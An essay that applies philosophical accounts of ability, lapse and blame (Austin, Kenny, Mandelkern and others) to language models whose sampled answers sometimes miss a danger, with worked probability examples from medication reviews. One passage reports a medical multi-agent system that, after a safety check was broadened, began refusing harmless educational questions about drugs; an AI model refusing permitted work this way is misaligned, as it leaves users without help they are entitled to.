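# Blame for Failures in Some Sampled Outputs: Capacity, Lapse and Failure Rates

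## A danger flagged in some runs and missed in others

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question. Most of the differences are in wording, but some are in substance. When the question contains a danger, one answer may warn of it and another may not. Philosophers of action have long argued over a similar problem, which is whether people who fail to do something they can usually do still had the ability on that occasion or lacked it. This matters for blame because people tend to blame one another for not using an ability they had, and to excuse one another for lacking it.

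Suppose a pharmacist gives a model a list of one patient's dozen medicines and asks whether anything needs attention. The list includes methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and ibuprofen, a common painkiller that can slow the kidneys' clearance of methotrexate and let it build up to toxic levels. She does this ten times, changing nothing in between. Seven answers warn about the two drugs, while the other three discuss only the patient's blood pressure tablets.

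The numbers are invented, but the pattern is real. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran the records of patients in north-west England through a model ten times per patient. Once the system had flagged a patient as needing attention, it flagged the same patient again in 96.4 per cent of further runs. A clinician who graded a single run found 206 patients with a real problem, and the system had flagged every one. At a re-flag rate of 96.4 per cent, though, a fresh run would catch about 199 of them and miss seven. (The clinician graded with the system's answers in view, which may have hidden some misses in the first run too.)

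Newer models vary as well. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), models answered each computer security question ten times. When asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 gave two answers that contradicted each other on what HTTPS guarantees. Both scored nine or higher for quality.

### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the procedure with a small example. The model takes the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose there are only four candidates, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

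probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. At T = 1 the four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1. It selects the first token if the number is below 0.637, the second if it is from 0.637 up to 0.839, and so on. It therefore selects a token other than the highest-scoring one more than a third of the time. The program adds the selected token to the text and repeats the procedure on the longer text, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can change everything that follows.

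The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The chance that a run flags the danger, p, is the sum of these products over every possible answer that contains the warning. This sum has too many terms to compute directly, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 ways to write the next twenty. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose the answer about the medicines turns to drug interactions with probability 0.6 and to doses with probability 0.4. Every answer that turns to interactions names methotrexate and ibuprofen, and an answer that turns to doses goes on to name them with probability 0.25. Then p = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7.

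Setting the temperature to zero normally removes the variation between runs, but not necessarily the misses. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the top token (in the four-token example, it rises from 0.637 to 0.869 at T = 0.5), and at zero the program normally takes the top token every time. In the toy case, the warning would then appear in every run. But if the 0.6 and the 0.4 at the first fork were swapped, the warning would appear in no runs at zero, whereas sampling would produce it in 55 per cent of them.

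Temperature zero does not remove all the variation either. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on which other requests the server is handling in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token scores highest when two have nearly equal scores.

When sampling is on, the draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly from the same starting value. Hydari and Iqbal show that a model gives the same answer again when the starting value, model, input and computing conditions are all fixed. So a run that flags the methotrexate and a run that misses it can use the same model and an identical list, and differ only in pseudo-random numbers unrelated to medicine.

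### One flag in ten runs, or ten

If the runs are independent, meaning that each makes fresh draws and none has access to the others' answers, two short formulas give the chances over n runs:

- at least one run flags the danger: 1 − (1 − p)^n
- every run flags the danger: p^n

Suppose the chance p that a run flags the danger is 0.9, and the number of runs n is 10. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.1^10, or 0.9999999999. The chance of a flag in every run is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. So over ten runs, the same model will almost certainly flag the danger at least once and will probably also miss it at least once. If p is 0.7, the chance of at least one flag barely changes, but the chance of a flag in every run drops to about 0.03.

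Engineers who test AI systems call these two quantities pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need the tool to work every time. A pharmacist who runs the list only once needs p instead, the chance that a single run flags the danger. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of p. They produce exactly seven flags 27 per cent of the time if p is 0.7, 12 per cent if p is 0.5 and 6 per cent if p is 0.9.

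The phrase "seven times out of ten" is also ambiguous. A *sample* is one output drawn from a model for a given input, and an *instance* is one input or situation. Ten runs on one patient's list are ten samples on one instance, while one run on each of ten patients' lists gives one sample on each of ten instances. Both could produce seven warnings and three misses. But with ten patients, the model might always catch the danger for seven of them and never catch it for the other three, in which case chance would play no part in the result.

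*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, with twenty runs each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31 per cent of all runs. If that had been its chance on every task, its chance of twenty successes in a row would be about one in 50,000. Estimated from each task's own success rate, that chance averages 46.89 per cent, which is possible only if the model almost always succeeds on a large block of tasks and does poorly on many others. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89 per cent of the tasks, but its average chance of succeeding all twenty times was 17.60 per cent. Mixed results on the same task are also common. The older GPT-5.2 always succeeded on 44 tasks, never on 77, and sometimes on the remaining 386.

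### Capacity, lapse and lack

A *capacity*, or ability, is something an agent or system can do, whether or not it does it on a given occasion. A *lapse* is a failure to use a capacity that one has on that occasion. A *lack* is the absence of the capacity, so an occasional success is luck. The three failures to warn could be lapses by a model that can spot the danger, or the seven warnings could be luck from a model that can't.

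"Able" has more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the main division with a tennis player. When she stands at the service line with ball and racquet, she has the *specific ability* to serve, meaning she can do it on that occasion. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the *general ability* to serve, which she gained through training. Similarly, a golfer who is good at short putts can still miss one, as in Austin's well-known example. For the model, the general ability would be to spot dangerous pairs of drugs, and the specific ability would be to spot this pair in this run.

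The tennis player without a racquet is an easy case because the obstacle is visible. A run that misses the methotrexate has no visible obstacle, since the list is complete, the model is working normally, and only the draw came out differently. One can treat the unlucky draw as a circumstance that took away the specific ability for that run, as a missing racquet would, which makes the miss something less than a lapse. Or one can treat it as the way in which an ability that was present failed to operate. I see no measurement of the model that would decide between these readings, because they imply the same outputs and probabilities.

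A success can also show very little about ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple sense, but an intentional ability also requires some control over the result. A program that attached a methotrexate warning to seven in ten lists at random would match the model's record on the pharmacist's list. Unlike the model, it would warn just as often on harmless lists.

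The patient records from north-west England allow a rough version of that check. Among patients whom the system had not flagged at first, Normand and colleagues found that 62.9 per cent of further runs left them unflagged, so 37.1 per cent raised a concern. Among patients whom the system had flagged before, 96.4 per cent did. If the flags were random, the two rates would match, so the flags depend on something in the record. They might still depend on the wrong thing, such as the number of medicines, and 37.1 per cent is a high rate of spurious warnings.

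Changing the input slightly gives better evidence of lapses. *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well models choose medicines, includes 137 cases in which one of two Gemini models picked a drug that the patient's record listed as an allergy. The researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt and ran each case again. In 117 of the 137, the model no longer picked any such drug. Evidently it could use the information but had overlooked it in the middle of a long text. If the answers were sampled, however, a plain rerun would have corrected some of the errors by chance. A reminder also changes the situation, so success with it is stronger evidence of a general ability to avoid listed allergies than of a specific ability to do so on the original prompt.

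### What this has to do with blame

If a pharmacist and a visitor who has never heard of methotrexate both overlook the danger, the pharmacist is open to blame in a way the visitor is not, because the pharmacist could have noticed it. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy starts from the ordinary rule that ignorance excuses unless the person is culpable for the ignorance itself, and explains that culpability through the capacities the person had. The general position is called capacitarianism. As the philosopher Ayars summarizes it, an agent is culpable for a wrong she did not know she was doing if she had, but failed to exercise, the capacity to be aware of it. Ayars adds that capacitarians need to explain which capacities count.

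Some philosophers reject this view and hold that blame requires actual awareness, either at the time or at some earlier point when the person could have prevented the ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats it as an open question whether the capacity for awareness is enough. On the stricter view, a pure oversight might be blameless even in someone fully able to avoid it. Both sides still need to know whether the person had the capacity, at least to tell whether they disagree about the case.

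Researchers disagree about whether a model is a fit target for blame at all. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a random draw from a learned distribution is not a choice, and that responsibility lies with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the model. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) hold in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some AI systems can be blameworthy in one limited sense, because their conduct can express a lack of good will, which makes disapproval of them fitting.

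The pharmacist's ten runs raise three questions, which can have different answers. The first is what the seven warnings show about capacity. They show that the model can produce the warning, but a program that answers at random can do that too, so the number of successes cannot establish capacity without some account of how the model produced them.

It is unclear whether any single miss is culpable. If the model had the capacity to flag the danger in the fourth run but didn't, the miss looks like a lapse, and lapses are ordinarily culpable. But with p at 0.7, some misses are expected, and the fourth run differs from the fifth only in the random draw.

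Can a failure rate be blameworthy even if no single miss is? A 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous pair of drugs exists before any run, and the operator, meaning whoever puts the system to use, can measure it and try to lower it. Lowering it may worsen performance elsewhere. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system built from several AI agents, which had to check each drug against the patient's condition whenever it wrote a document such as a patient leaflet. Extending the check to every kind of task lowered the overall score by 13.8 percentage points in a trial on 50 cases, because the system began refusing harmless educational questions that mentioned a drug.

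## Austin's missed putt

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave the lecture "Ifs and Cans" to the British Academy in 1956. In a long footnote to the text, which appears in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961), Austin misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed that putt, with everything just as it was at that moment, and not only that he is good at short putts. If he is right, someone can try to do a thing, fail, and still have had the ability to do it on that occasion. If he is wrong, every failed attempt shows that the person lacked the ability at the time, however skilled they are.

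### "If I had chosen" and "if I had tried"

The footnote is part of an argument about free will. In his *Ethics*, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore asked whether anyone could ever have acted differently. He said that one morning he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes but could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, so there must be some sense in which people could have done things they did not do. Determinists seem to deny this, since they hold that everything has an earlier cause and that once the cause has occurred, nothing else can follow. Moore suggested that "I could have" means "I should have, if I had chosen" ("should" being the older form of "would" after "I"). A determinist can accept this, because a different choice would have been a different cause.

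Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of "could have". Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace it to David Hume in 1748. They report that many analytic philosophers accepted it until Austin and then Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1960s.

Austin's colleague Nowell-Smith defended a similar analysis with blame in mind. He thought we might be unable to blame people for things unless it is sometimes true that they could have acted otherwise. His example was a man who read *Persuasion* in bed last night. The man could have read *Emma*, but not *Werther*, because he knows no German. According to Nowell-Smith, saying that he could have read *Emma* means that he would have read it if there had been a copy, if he had not gone blind, and so on, and if he had wanted to read it more than to do anything else.

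Moore's argument needs the "if" in "I could have if I had chosen" to state a cause, and Austin's main objection is that it does not. From a causal statement such as "If I ran, I panted", it follows that if I did not pant, I did not run, but it does not follow that I panted. From "I could have if I had chosen", it follows that I could have, but not that if I could not have, I had not chosen to. Austin compares "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether you want them or not.

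Austin argues against Nowell-Smith that what a man would do depends on his motives, while what he could do often does not. Someone who read *Emma* the day before yesterday could have read it again yesterday, but may well not have wanted to. Saying that he would have read it if there had been a copy also implies that there was no copy, in which case he could not have read it.

These objections do not rule out one version of the analysis, which Austin admits has some plausibility. According to this version, saying that someone could have done something means that he would have succeeded if he had tried. His motives no longer complicate the analysis, because the condition already supposes that he tries. Austin uses the missed putt to argue against this version.

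### The footnote

Suppose "he could have holed it" means "he would have holed it if he had tried". Austin tried and missed, so the second statement is false, and according to this analysis he could not have holed the putt. Austin insists that he could have. If he is right, a person can have an ability even when the matching conditional is false, so the two statements cannot mean the same thing.

A defender might change the condition and say that Austin would have holed the putt on a drier green or in a lighter wind. Austin grants that this may well be so, but says he is talking about "conditions as they precisely were". Likewise, he says that "I can hole it this time" does not mean that he will hole it if he tries, since he may try and miss, yet not be convinced that he could not have done it.

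Lehrer gave another counterexample to the analysis, which Storrs-Fox (2023) retells in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*. Celia has a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, which remind her of blood. She cannot try to take one, though she would succeed if she did try. The conditional is therefore true of her even though she lacks the ability, the reverse of Austin's case, where the ability is supposedly present. Philosophers generally accept the lesson of Celia's case, and some have repaired the analysis by requiring that trying be a realistic possibility for the person. This repair does not address Austin's missed putt, because he did try.

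Austin says that further experiments may confirm his belief that he was able to hole the putt he missed. He does not describe them, but the obvious one is to put the ball back and putt again. If he holes nineteen of the next twenty, his claim looks reasonable, and if he misses nineteen, he should probably withdraw it. But he makes these putts later, with a slightly different stance and the memory of the miss, so they are only inductive evidence about the first putt.

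Austin thinks induction from other occasions is good enough evidence for a claim about what someone could have done on a particular one. Nowell-Smith had argued that evidence for "he could have read *Emma*" has to come from other evenings, and that the statement therefore cannot be a straightforward claim about the evening in question. Austin replies that "the next mule born will be sterile" also rests on other cases, yet is a straightforward claim. The reply is fair, but we would also expect nineteen successes out of twenty if Austin had a lasting skill at short putts and, for some reason, could not have holed that particular one.

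Austin then raises an objection. If he tried his hardest and missed, surely something caused him to fail and made him unable to succeed, so he could not have holed the putt. He grants that a modern belief in science, in there being an explanation of everything, may lead us to agree. But he answers that this belief does not fit the older ones "enshrined" in the word "can". According to those, a human ability is "inherently liable not to produce success, on occasion, and that for no reason". In brackets, he wonders whether bad luck and bad form are sometimes reasons.

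Austin's answer is about what a word means. *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why he gave words so much weight, though such an answer may seem weak against science. He believed that everyday language preserves distinctions that many generations have found worth drawing, and that these are likely to be sounder than anything a philosopher invents in an afternoon. But he thought the study of language was only a first step, and that a theory might end up revising what we say. At the end of the lecture he concedes that determinism may be true, and claims only that it appears inconsistent with what we ordinarily say. So the footnote leaves open the possibility that golfers who say "I could have holed it" are mistaken.

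Austin may have conceded more than he had to. The objection is that the miss must have had a cause, and that the golfer was therefore unable to make the putt. Austin resists the first step by saying that abilities sometimes fail for no reason, but the second step is at least as doubtful. Storrs-Fox, drawing on work by Chandra Sripada, points out that nearly every action depends on a long sequence of small mental steps over which people have little control. Random variation in the nervous system can disrupt one of these steps and make a tennis player, for example, hit a serve slightly too hard. An error of that kind could fully explain a missed putt. Unlike a hand that grabs the club, it is part of how anybody putts. If the ability disappeared whenever such an error occurred, the error could never count as a failure of the ability.

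The difference between the two sorts of cause matters because Austin says elsewhere in the lecture that to be prevented from doing something is to be made unable to do it. A hand on the club clearly prevents the putt. He needs a small misfire in the nerves not to count as preventing it, but he gives no test for telling the two apart.

### Ability, opportunity and the "all-in" sense

Towards the end of the lecture, Austin separates several uses of "can". In "He could have smashed that lob, only he is no good at the smash", the tennis player had the opportunity but lacks the ability. In "He could have read *Emma* but he had no copy", the reverse is true. In what Austin calls the "all-in" sense, a person can do something only if he has both. He regards this as the central use of the word, from which the others branch off.

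Austin does not return to the putt here, but the distinction shows why it is a difficult case. With most failures we can say what the person lacked, such as the copy of *Emma* or the skill at the smash. Austin had a ball, a club, a very short putt and enough skill to hole it. It seems he could, in the all-in sense, have holed the putt he missed.

The all-in sense is close to what the last section called a specific ability. Storrs-Fox's example of someone with only the general ability is the tennis champion Rafael Nadal when he is sick in bed and unable to serve. Storrs-Fox reads the footnote as Austin's claim that, unlike the sick Nadal, he had the specific ability when he was on the green.

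### Only a general ability?

The lecture drew replies within a few years, including one from Nowell-Smith in 1960. Locke (1962), in *Ifs and Cans Revisited*, took the basic problem to be which sense of "can" we use when we say that a person could have done what he did not do. Philosophers still disagree about this in the case of the putt. According to Storrs-Fox, Bernard Berofsky and Morton White deny that Austin could have holed it on that occasion. They explain why his remark sounds true by granting that he had the general ability to hole putts like it on similar occasions.

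This view has several advantages. It explains the nineteen later successes and why the golfer kicks himself, since he has good reason to be annoyed at missing a putt he usually holes. It also doesn't require any failure to happen without a reason.

It is then hard to say what a specific ability would be. Storrs-Fox suggests that these philosophers might require it to be sure-fire, so that anyone who has it and tries is certain to succeed. If putting involves some real chance, then even a golfer who holes her putt was not certain to, so she lacked the specific ability to do what she just did. But Austin remarks in passing that in ordinary English, doing something is enough to show that one was able to do it. If there is no chance involved and the exact conditions settle every putt, then golfers have the specific ability to hole the putts that go in and no others, so "She tried, and she could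 have succeeded" would be true only of people who did succeed.

The view also puts Austin in the same class as Nadal in bed, since both have the general ability and lack the specific one. Yet Austin faced no obstacle comparable to Nadal's. Berofsky and White could say that Austin, unlike Nadal, also had the opportunity. But Austin's all-in sense of "can" is roughly general ability plus opportunity, so the disagreement here is partly about words. The remaining question is whether he lacked some further ability, tied to the exact state of things at the moment of the stroke.

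Storrs-Fox lists Maria Alvarez, Michael Fara, Romy Jaster, Alfred Mele, Irving Thalberg and Kadri Vihvelin on Austin's side. Mele and Jaster treat abilities as more or less reliable, so someone can have the ability to hole a putt and still miss. Fara and Vihvelin analyse abilities as dispositions, properties like the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would survive a fall. Similarly, a golfer might keep the ability to hole a putt while something interferes with it.

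The foam also shows the weakness of the comparison. The glass is fragile in general, but it is far from clear whether it can break while in the foam, and that is the question that corresponds to Austin's. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, similarly distinguishes global abilities from local ones, which are tied to particular circumstances. She argues that, given this distinction, dispositional accounts fail to show that moral responsibility requires either sort of ability to do otherwise. A dispositional analysis can therefore support Austin only if it explains why the ability survives in the exact circumstances of the miss.

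### Dennett's slightly different putts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agrees that Austin could have holed the putt but rejects Austin's insistence on the precise conditions. Steward (2006) examines Dennett's argument in *Determinism and Inevitability*. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett treats the question as one about possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. We choose a set of worlds and see whether Austin holes the putt in any of them. Dennett's "narrow method" admits only worlds identical to ours just before the stroke. He defines determinism as the thesis that at any instant exactly one future is physically possible. If determinism is true, the narrow method leaves only the actual world, in which Austin misses.

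Dennett thinks this is the wrong method for almost any question about what things can do. By the same standard, a steamship travelling at 20 knots could travel at no other speed. We should also consider worlds that differ from ours in a few very minor respects, and if Austin holes the putt in one of those, he could have holed it. "Could have" is then compatible with determinism. In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism*, Taylor and Dennett quote the footnote as a case of Austin entertaining the opposite view, that nobody in a deterministic universe can truthfully say "I could have done otherwise".

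Steward replies that this is little comfort to someone worried about freedom. Such a person wants to know what he could have done in the actual situation, but Dennett tells him about slightly different situations.

She also argues that possible worlds give us the wrong verb. Suppose a duck quacked as Austin putted. If he holes the putt in all the nearby worlds where the duck keeps quiet, we can conclude that he *would* have holed it but for the duck. If he holes it in only some of them, he *might* have, which could be true of a man with no skill at golf. If he holes it in most of them, he *would very likely* have. None of these means that he *could* have holed it, in the sense of having the ability. If the quack gave Austin the idea of attempting the putt, then without the duck he would probably not have holed it, because he would not have tried, but he still could have. Asking whether he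 *could* have holed it in each of the nearby worlds doesn't help, since answering that would require a further set of worlds, and so on without end.

Steward's own account concerns only the actual world. To say that Austin could have holed the putt is to say that he had an ability that made his success likely. He was a good golfer on form, the putt was short and the wind was light. Adding "given conditions as they precisely were" makes no difference, because the claim was already about those conditions. The phrase would matter only if we could ask what Austin would have done had everything been exactly as it was, but that is the same as asking what he did.

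I think the point about "might" is the most damaging to Dennett, since one lucky putt in a neighbouring world is poor evidence of an ability. His approach can handle the duck more easily, because one could look only at worlds in which Austin tries and ask how often he succeeds. Steward allows that abilities may ultimately be facts about what people would very likely do if they tried. But she claims that English does not treat them that way, so her argument has the same limit as Austin's.

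Her conclusion also has a drawback that Dennett's avoids. She holds that everyday claims about what people could have done are inconsistent with there only ever being one physically possible future, and she takes this as a reason to doubt determinism. Someone more confident of determinism could accept the inconsistency and conclude instead that Austin could not have holed the putt.

### From the putt to blame

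Nobody deserves moral blame for missing a putt, so a different example helps. A lifeguard throws a rope to a swimmer a few metres away. She almost always lands this throw, but this time she tries and the rope falls short.

Dray (1962), in *Choosing and Doing*, says that philosophers regard the truth of "He could have done otherwise" as a necessary condition of moral responsibility. Suppose that is correct, that "could" refers to the occasion itself, and that someone who misses, as Austin did with his putt, had only a general ability to succeed. Then the lifeguard could not have landed that throw, and we cannot blame her for missing on the ground that she could have succeeded. The same would apply to every honest attempt that fails. We might still blame her for something else, such as leaving the rope in a tangle or not throwing it again.

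General ability alone can't be enough for blame, because a lifeguard at home with a fever has it too, and nobody blames her for failing to save the swimmer. Requiring both general ability and opportunity is more promising. It excuses the lifeguard with the fever and leaves the one with the rope open to blame, without settling whether the one with the rope had some further ability at the instant of the throw. Those who think determinism rules out responsibility will say that this leaves out the ability that matters. Other philosophers deny that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. Sekatskaya and Schurz mention Harry Frankfurt and Dennett among them, and call the move radical, because denying that we can choose otherwise looks very close to denying free will.

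Even if Austin is right and the lifeguard could have landed the throw, that is necessary for blaming her for missing but may not be sufficient. A colleague who saw the swimmer and never reached for the rope had an ability and did not use it, which is clearly a lapse. The lifeguard did use her ability, and it failed, as Austin says abilities are liable to do. Golfers who kick themselves over a short putt often suspect that they hurried it or looked up too soon. If Austin really did try his hardest, he has no such lapse to regret, even though he could have holed the putt.

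## The beginner who hits the bull's-eye

Austin had the skill to hole his putt but missed. In a 1976 article on human abilities, the philosopher Anthony Kenny described the reverse case, a hopeless darts player who hits the bull "once in a lifetime". Kenny also used himself as an example. He could never remember whether "seize" follows the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and was right about half the time. In his view, when he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly although he could not spell it.

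Both examples count against Austin's assumption that doing something is enough to show that one was able to do it. If Kenny is right, we can be wrong to infer ability from a success, just as we can be wrong to infer inability from a miss.

### Success and control

Nobody thinks the hopeless player has a general ability to hit bull's-eyes. In *Causal dependence in ability and actuality*, Nadathur (2020) discusses a man called Brown who hits three bull's-eyes in a row at a shooting gallery. He had already fired 600 rounds without coming close, and his later shots were just as wild. We can say that Brown was able to hit three in a row, but that doesn't make him good at target practice.

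Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, suspects that Kenny conflated the two claims. Kenny says that the darts player could not repeat the shot, which sounds like a remark about general ability. But the "seize" example is about particular occasions. So is the real dispute, which is whether the hopeless player was able to hit the bull on the throw that hit it.

Two principles give opposite answers:

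- Success: if someone tries to do a thing and does it, she was able to do it on that occasion.
- Control: someone is able to do a thing on an occasion only if doing it is substantially under her control.

A fluke is a success that was not under the person's control, so the principles cannot both be true.

The success principle is hard to deny after a hit. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan imagines a terrible darts player who argues that he hit the bull's-eye on that throw, so he was able to. We seem obliged to agree. It also sounds wrong to say before throwing, "I can't hit it on this throw, but I might." If ability required control, a bad player should be able to say this sensibly, because he knows that he lacks control and that flukes happen.

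Kenny's card case supports the control principle. In Mandelkern's version, Alice shuffles an ordinary pack and will draw one card at random. Kenny thinks it false that she can draw a red card and false that she can draw a black one, since she has no control over the colour. But she will certainly draw one or the other. Suppose she is trying for each colour, because either a heart or a club would win her the game. Whichever colour she draws, the success principle implies that she was able to draw a card of that colour, so one of the two claims Kenny rejects must be true.

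Boylan makes the result look worse by dividing a dartboard into a million numbered regions. A poor player who never misses the whole board is sure to hit one of them. By the same reasoning, there is some particular region that he can hit on this throw, which is hard to believe of someone who can't reliably hit the top half. Fusco (2020), in *Agential Free Choice*, has a similar example with a fair coin. I say that either I can flip it so that it lands heads or I can flip it so that it lands tails, but when you ask which, I have no idea. Fusco thinks I should admit instead that I can do neither, although the coin might land heads.

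### One throw in a thousand

One well-known account of ability makes the success principle true almost automatically. According to the *existential analysis*, which goes back to Risto Hilpinen, David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, someone is able to do something if she does it in at least one accessible world. A world is accessible if it keeps the relevant facts about her and her circumstances as they are. A healthy swallow can fly because it flies in some world where its body is unchanged, while a penguin flies in none. The actual world is always accessible, since it matches itself. So anyone who does something does it in an accessible world, and was therefore able to do it.

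This analysis requires too little for ability. Mandelkern's example is Susie, an uncoordinated five-year-old who throws darts at a board and hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws. A hit is always compatible with her arm, her aim and the distance to the board. The existential analysis therefore implies that on every throw she is clearly able to hit the bull's-eye, but few people would agree if she said so before throwing.

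The conditional analysis, which Austin attacked, handles this case better. If "Susie is able to hit it" means "if she tries, she will hit it", then the claim is very doubtful before the throw, as it should be. The analysis also supports the success principle, because on most theories of "if", when someone tries and hits, it is true that she hits if she tries.

Philosophers had disagreed for decades about whether lucky successes show ability, relying mostly on their intuitions about cases like these. Mandelkern proposes a different kind of evidence by asking how probable it is that the person is able to do the thing.

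Susie will throw at three o'clock. Mandelkern says there is a 0.1 per cent chance that she will be able to hit the bull's-eye then, and the people he asked informally agreed. In a seminar handout, *Probabilities, Free Will*, Mandelkern (2024) also gives the example of getting Benjy into a carrier for the vet. He succeeds about one time in five, so the chance that he can do it this time is 20 per cent.

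The control principle implies a different chance that Susie is able to hit the bull's-eye. Everybody is certain that she has no real control over hitting it, so they should put that chance at zero. The existential analysis also gives the wrong chance. We are nearly certain that some accessible world contains a hit, so on that analysis the chance should be close to 100 per cent.

The success principle fits the answer of 0.1 per cent. If one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. So if trying to hit the bull's-eye and succeeding entails being able to hit it, the chance that Susie is able to hit it must be at least the chance that she tries and succeeds. This holds in all of Mandelkern's cases. He takes this as evidence for the principle, not proof, since other principles might produce the same pattern.

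Mandelkern treats Kenny's cards in the same way. The chance that Alice can draw a red card is 50 per cent, and so is the chance that she can draw a black one. One claim is true, but nobody knows which, so nobody should assert either. If the same holds for Boylan's dartboard, there would be a region the poor player can hit, though the chance that he can hit any given region would be perhaps one in a million. His boast would then be true, and would sound absurd only because it suggests that he knows which region it is.

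### Are people just judging the chance of a hit?

Susie's chance of hitting the bull's-eye at three o'clock is also 0.1 per cent. So perhaps when people are asked the strange question of how likely she is to be able to hit it, they answer the easier question of how likely she is to hit it.

Mandelkern replies with cases in which the two chances differ. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that Susie throws at all. The chance that she hits the bull's-eye falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1 per cent. Or suppose a basketball coach is choosing someone to take a free throw. Ginger makes 10 per cent of hers, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the coach sends her on. The chance that she scores is 2 per cent, but if the coach asks how likely it is that Ginger *can* score, the natural answer is 10. It remains 10 the next day, when everyone knows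 that she never left the bench and so certainly did not score. (Mandelkern finds this last judgment less clear in English, but speakers of Hindi and French gave him matching answers in their own languages, where the grammar separates the two questions better.)

This answers the original worry, but a similar one remains. In each case the answer equals the chance that the person succeeds *if she tries*, and people might report that familiar quantity when someone asks them an odd question about ability. Mandelkern instead explains the match by arguing that some version of the conditional analysis is right, so the question about ability is nearly the same as the question about success if she tries. He also points out that people usually recognise a mistake about probability once someone explains it, but he knows of no explanation that would move them from 0.1 per cent to zero. His case does not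 rest only on numbers, since it seems plainly true that Susie *might* be able to hit the bull's-eye, and this would be false if ability required a kind of control that she certainly lacks.

The conditional analysis also has problems, which Mandelkern regards as decisive against its simplest form. Suppose Susie steps into a lift on the ground floor, not knowing that someone has crossed the wires for the second and third floors. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will arrive at the third. Yet she can go to the second floor, because pressing the button for the third would take her there. Mandelkern therefore favours a version he developed with Ginger Schultheis and Boylan, in which someone is able to do a thing if there is *some* available action such that, if she tried that action, she would do the thing.

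The chance that someone can do something then depends heavily on what counts as one action. Louise has enough money for one ticket in a lottery with a thousand numbers. If her options are to buy a ticket or not, the chance that she can win is one in a thousand. If her options are to buy ticket 1, ticket 2 and so on, it is certain that she can win, because one of those purchases would win. Ordinary speech seems to allow both answers. But the analysis also allows intermediate answers that don't seem to match how anyone understands such claims. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which turns on an autopilot. If his options are to press a button from the first pair, the second pair and so on, the analysis puts the chance that he can turn it on at 50 per cent. Mandelkern calls this a real challenge and suggests that people divide actions either as finely or as coarsely as possible, though he admits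 that this is vague.

### The case for control

Defenders of control can deny in several ways that Susie is able to hit the bull's-eye. Fusco holds that ability requires a possible course of events in which the person's own powers secure the result. Accidental or "fluky" success is not enough, and nothing Susie can do secures a bull's-eye.

Willer, in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, links ability to understanding, so that an action is available to someone only if she understands well enough how to bring it about. If Mary can hit the board but can't aim at either half, and her dart lands in the top half, we attribute that to luck. Willer adds that people tend to call someone skilled when they think she has "a good chance at succeeding" if she tries. Mandelkern reads this as a minimum rate of success that an ability requires. Susie's rate is well below any reasonable minimum, but he objects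 that however small we make her chance of hitting, there seems to be at least that much chance that she is able to hit.

Boylan, who worked with Mandelkern on the earlier analysis, takes a middle position. He thinks an ability claim is true if some action open to the person would guarantee that she succeeds, and false if every action open to her would guarantee that she fails. An expert with a sure-fire shot can hit the bull's-eye, and someone whose every throw is bound to miss the board cannot. Most bad players meet neither condition, because their throws might hit or miss. Boylan says it is then *indeterminate* whether they can hit it, so the claim is neither true nor false.

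Once the dart lands, the question of whether the player was able to hit the bull's-eye is settled. If the dart hit, she performed an action that, looking back, leads to a hit, so it is now true that she *was* able to. This explains why we hesitate to say she can do it before the throw but concede afterwards that she could. It also explains why "I can't, but I might" sounds wrong, since "I can't" would be true only if every available throw were bound to miss. The drawback is that whether she was able to hit the bull's-eye on that occasion seems to change afterwards, although nothing about her at the time was different.

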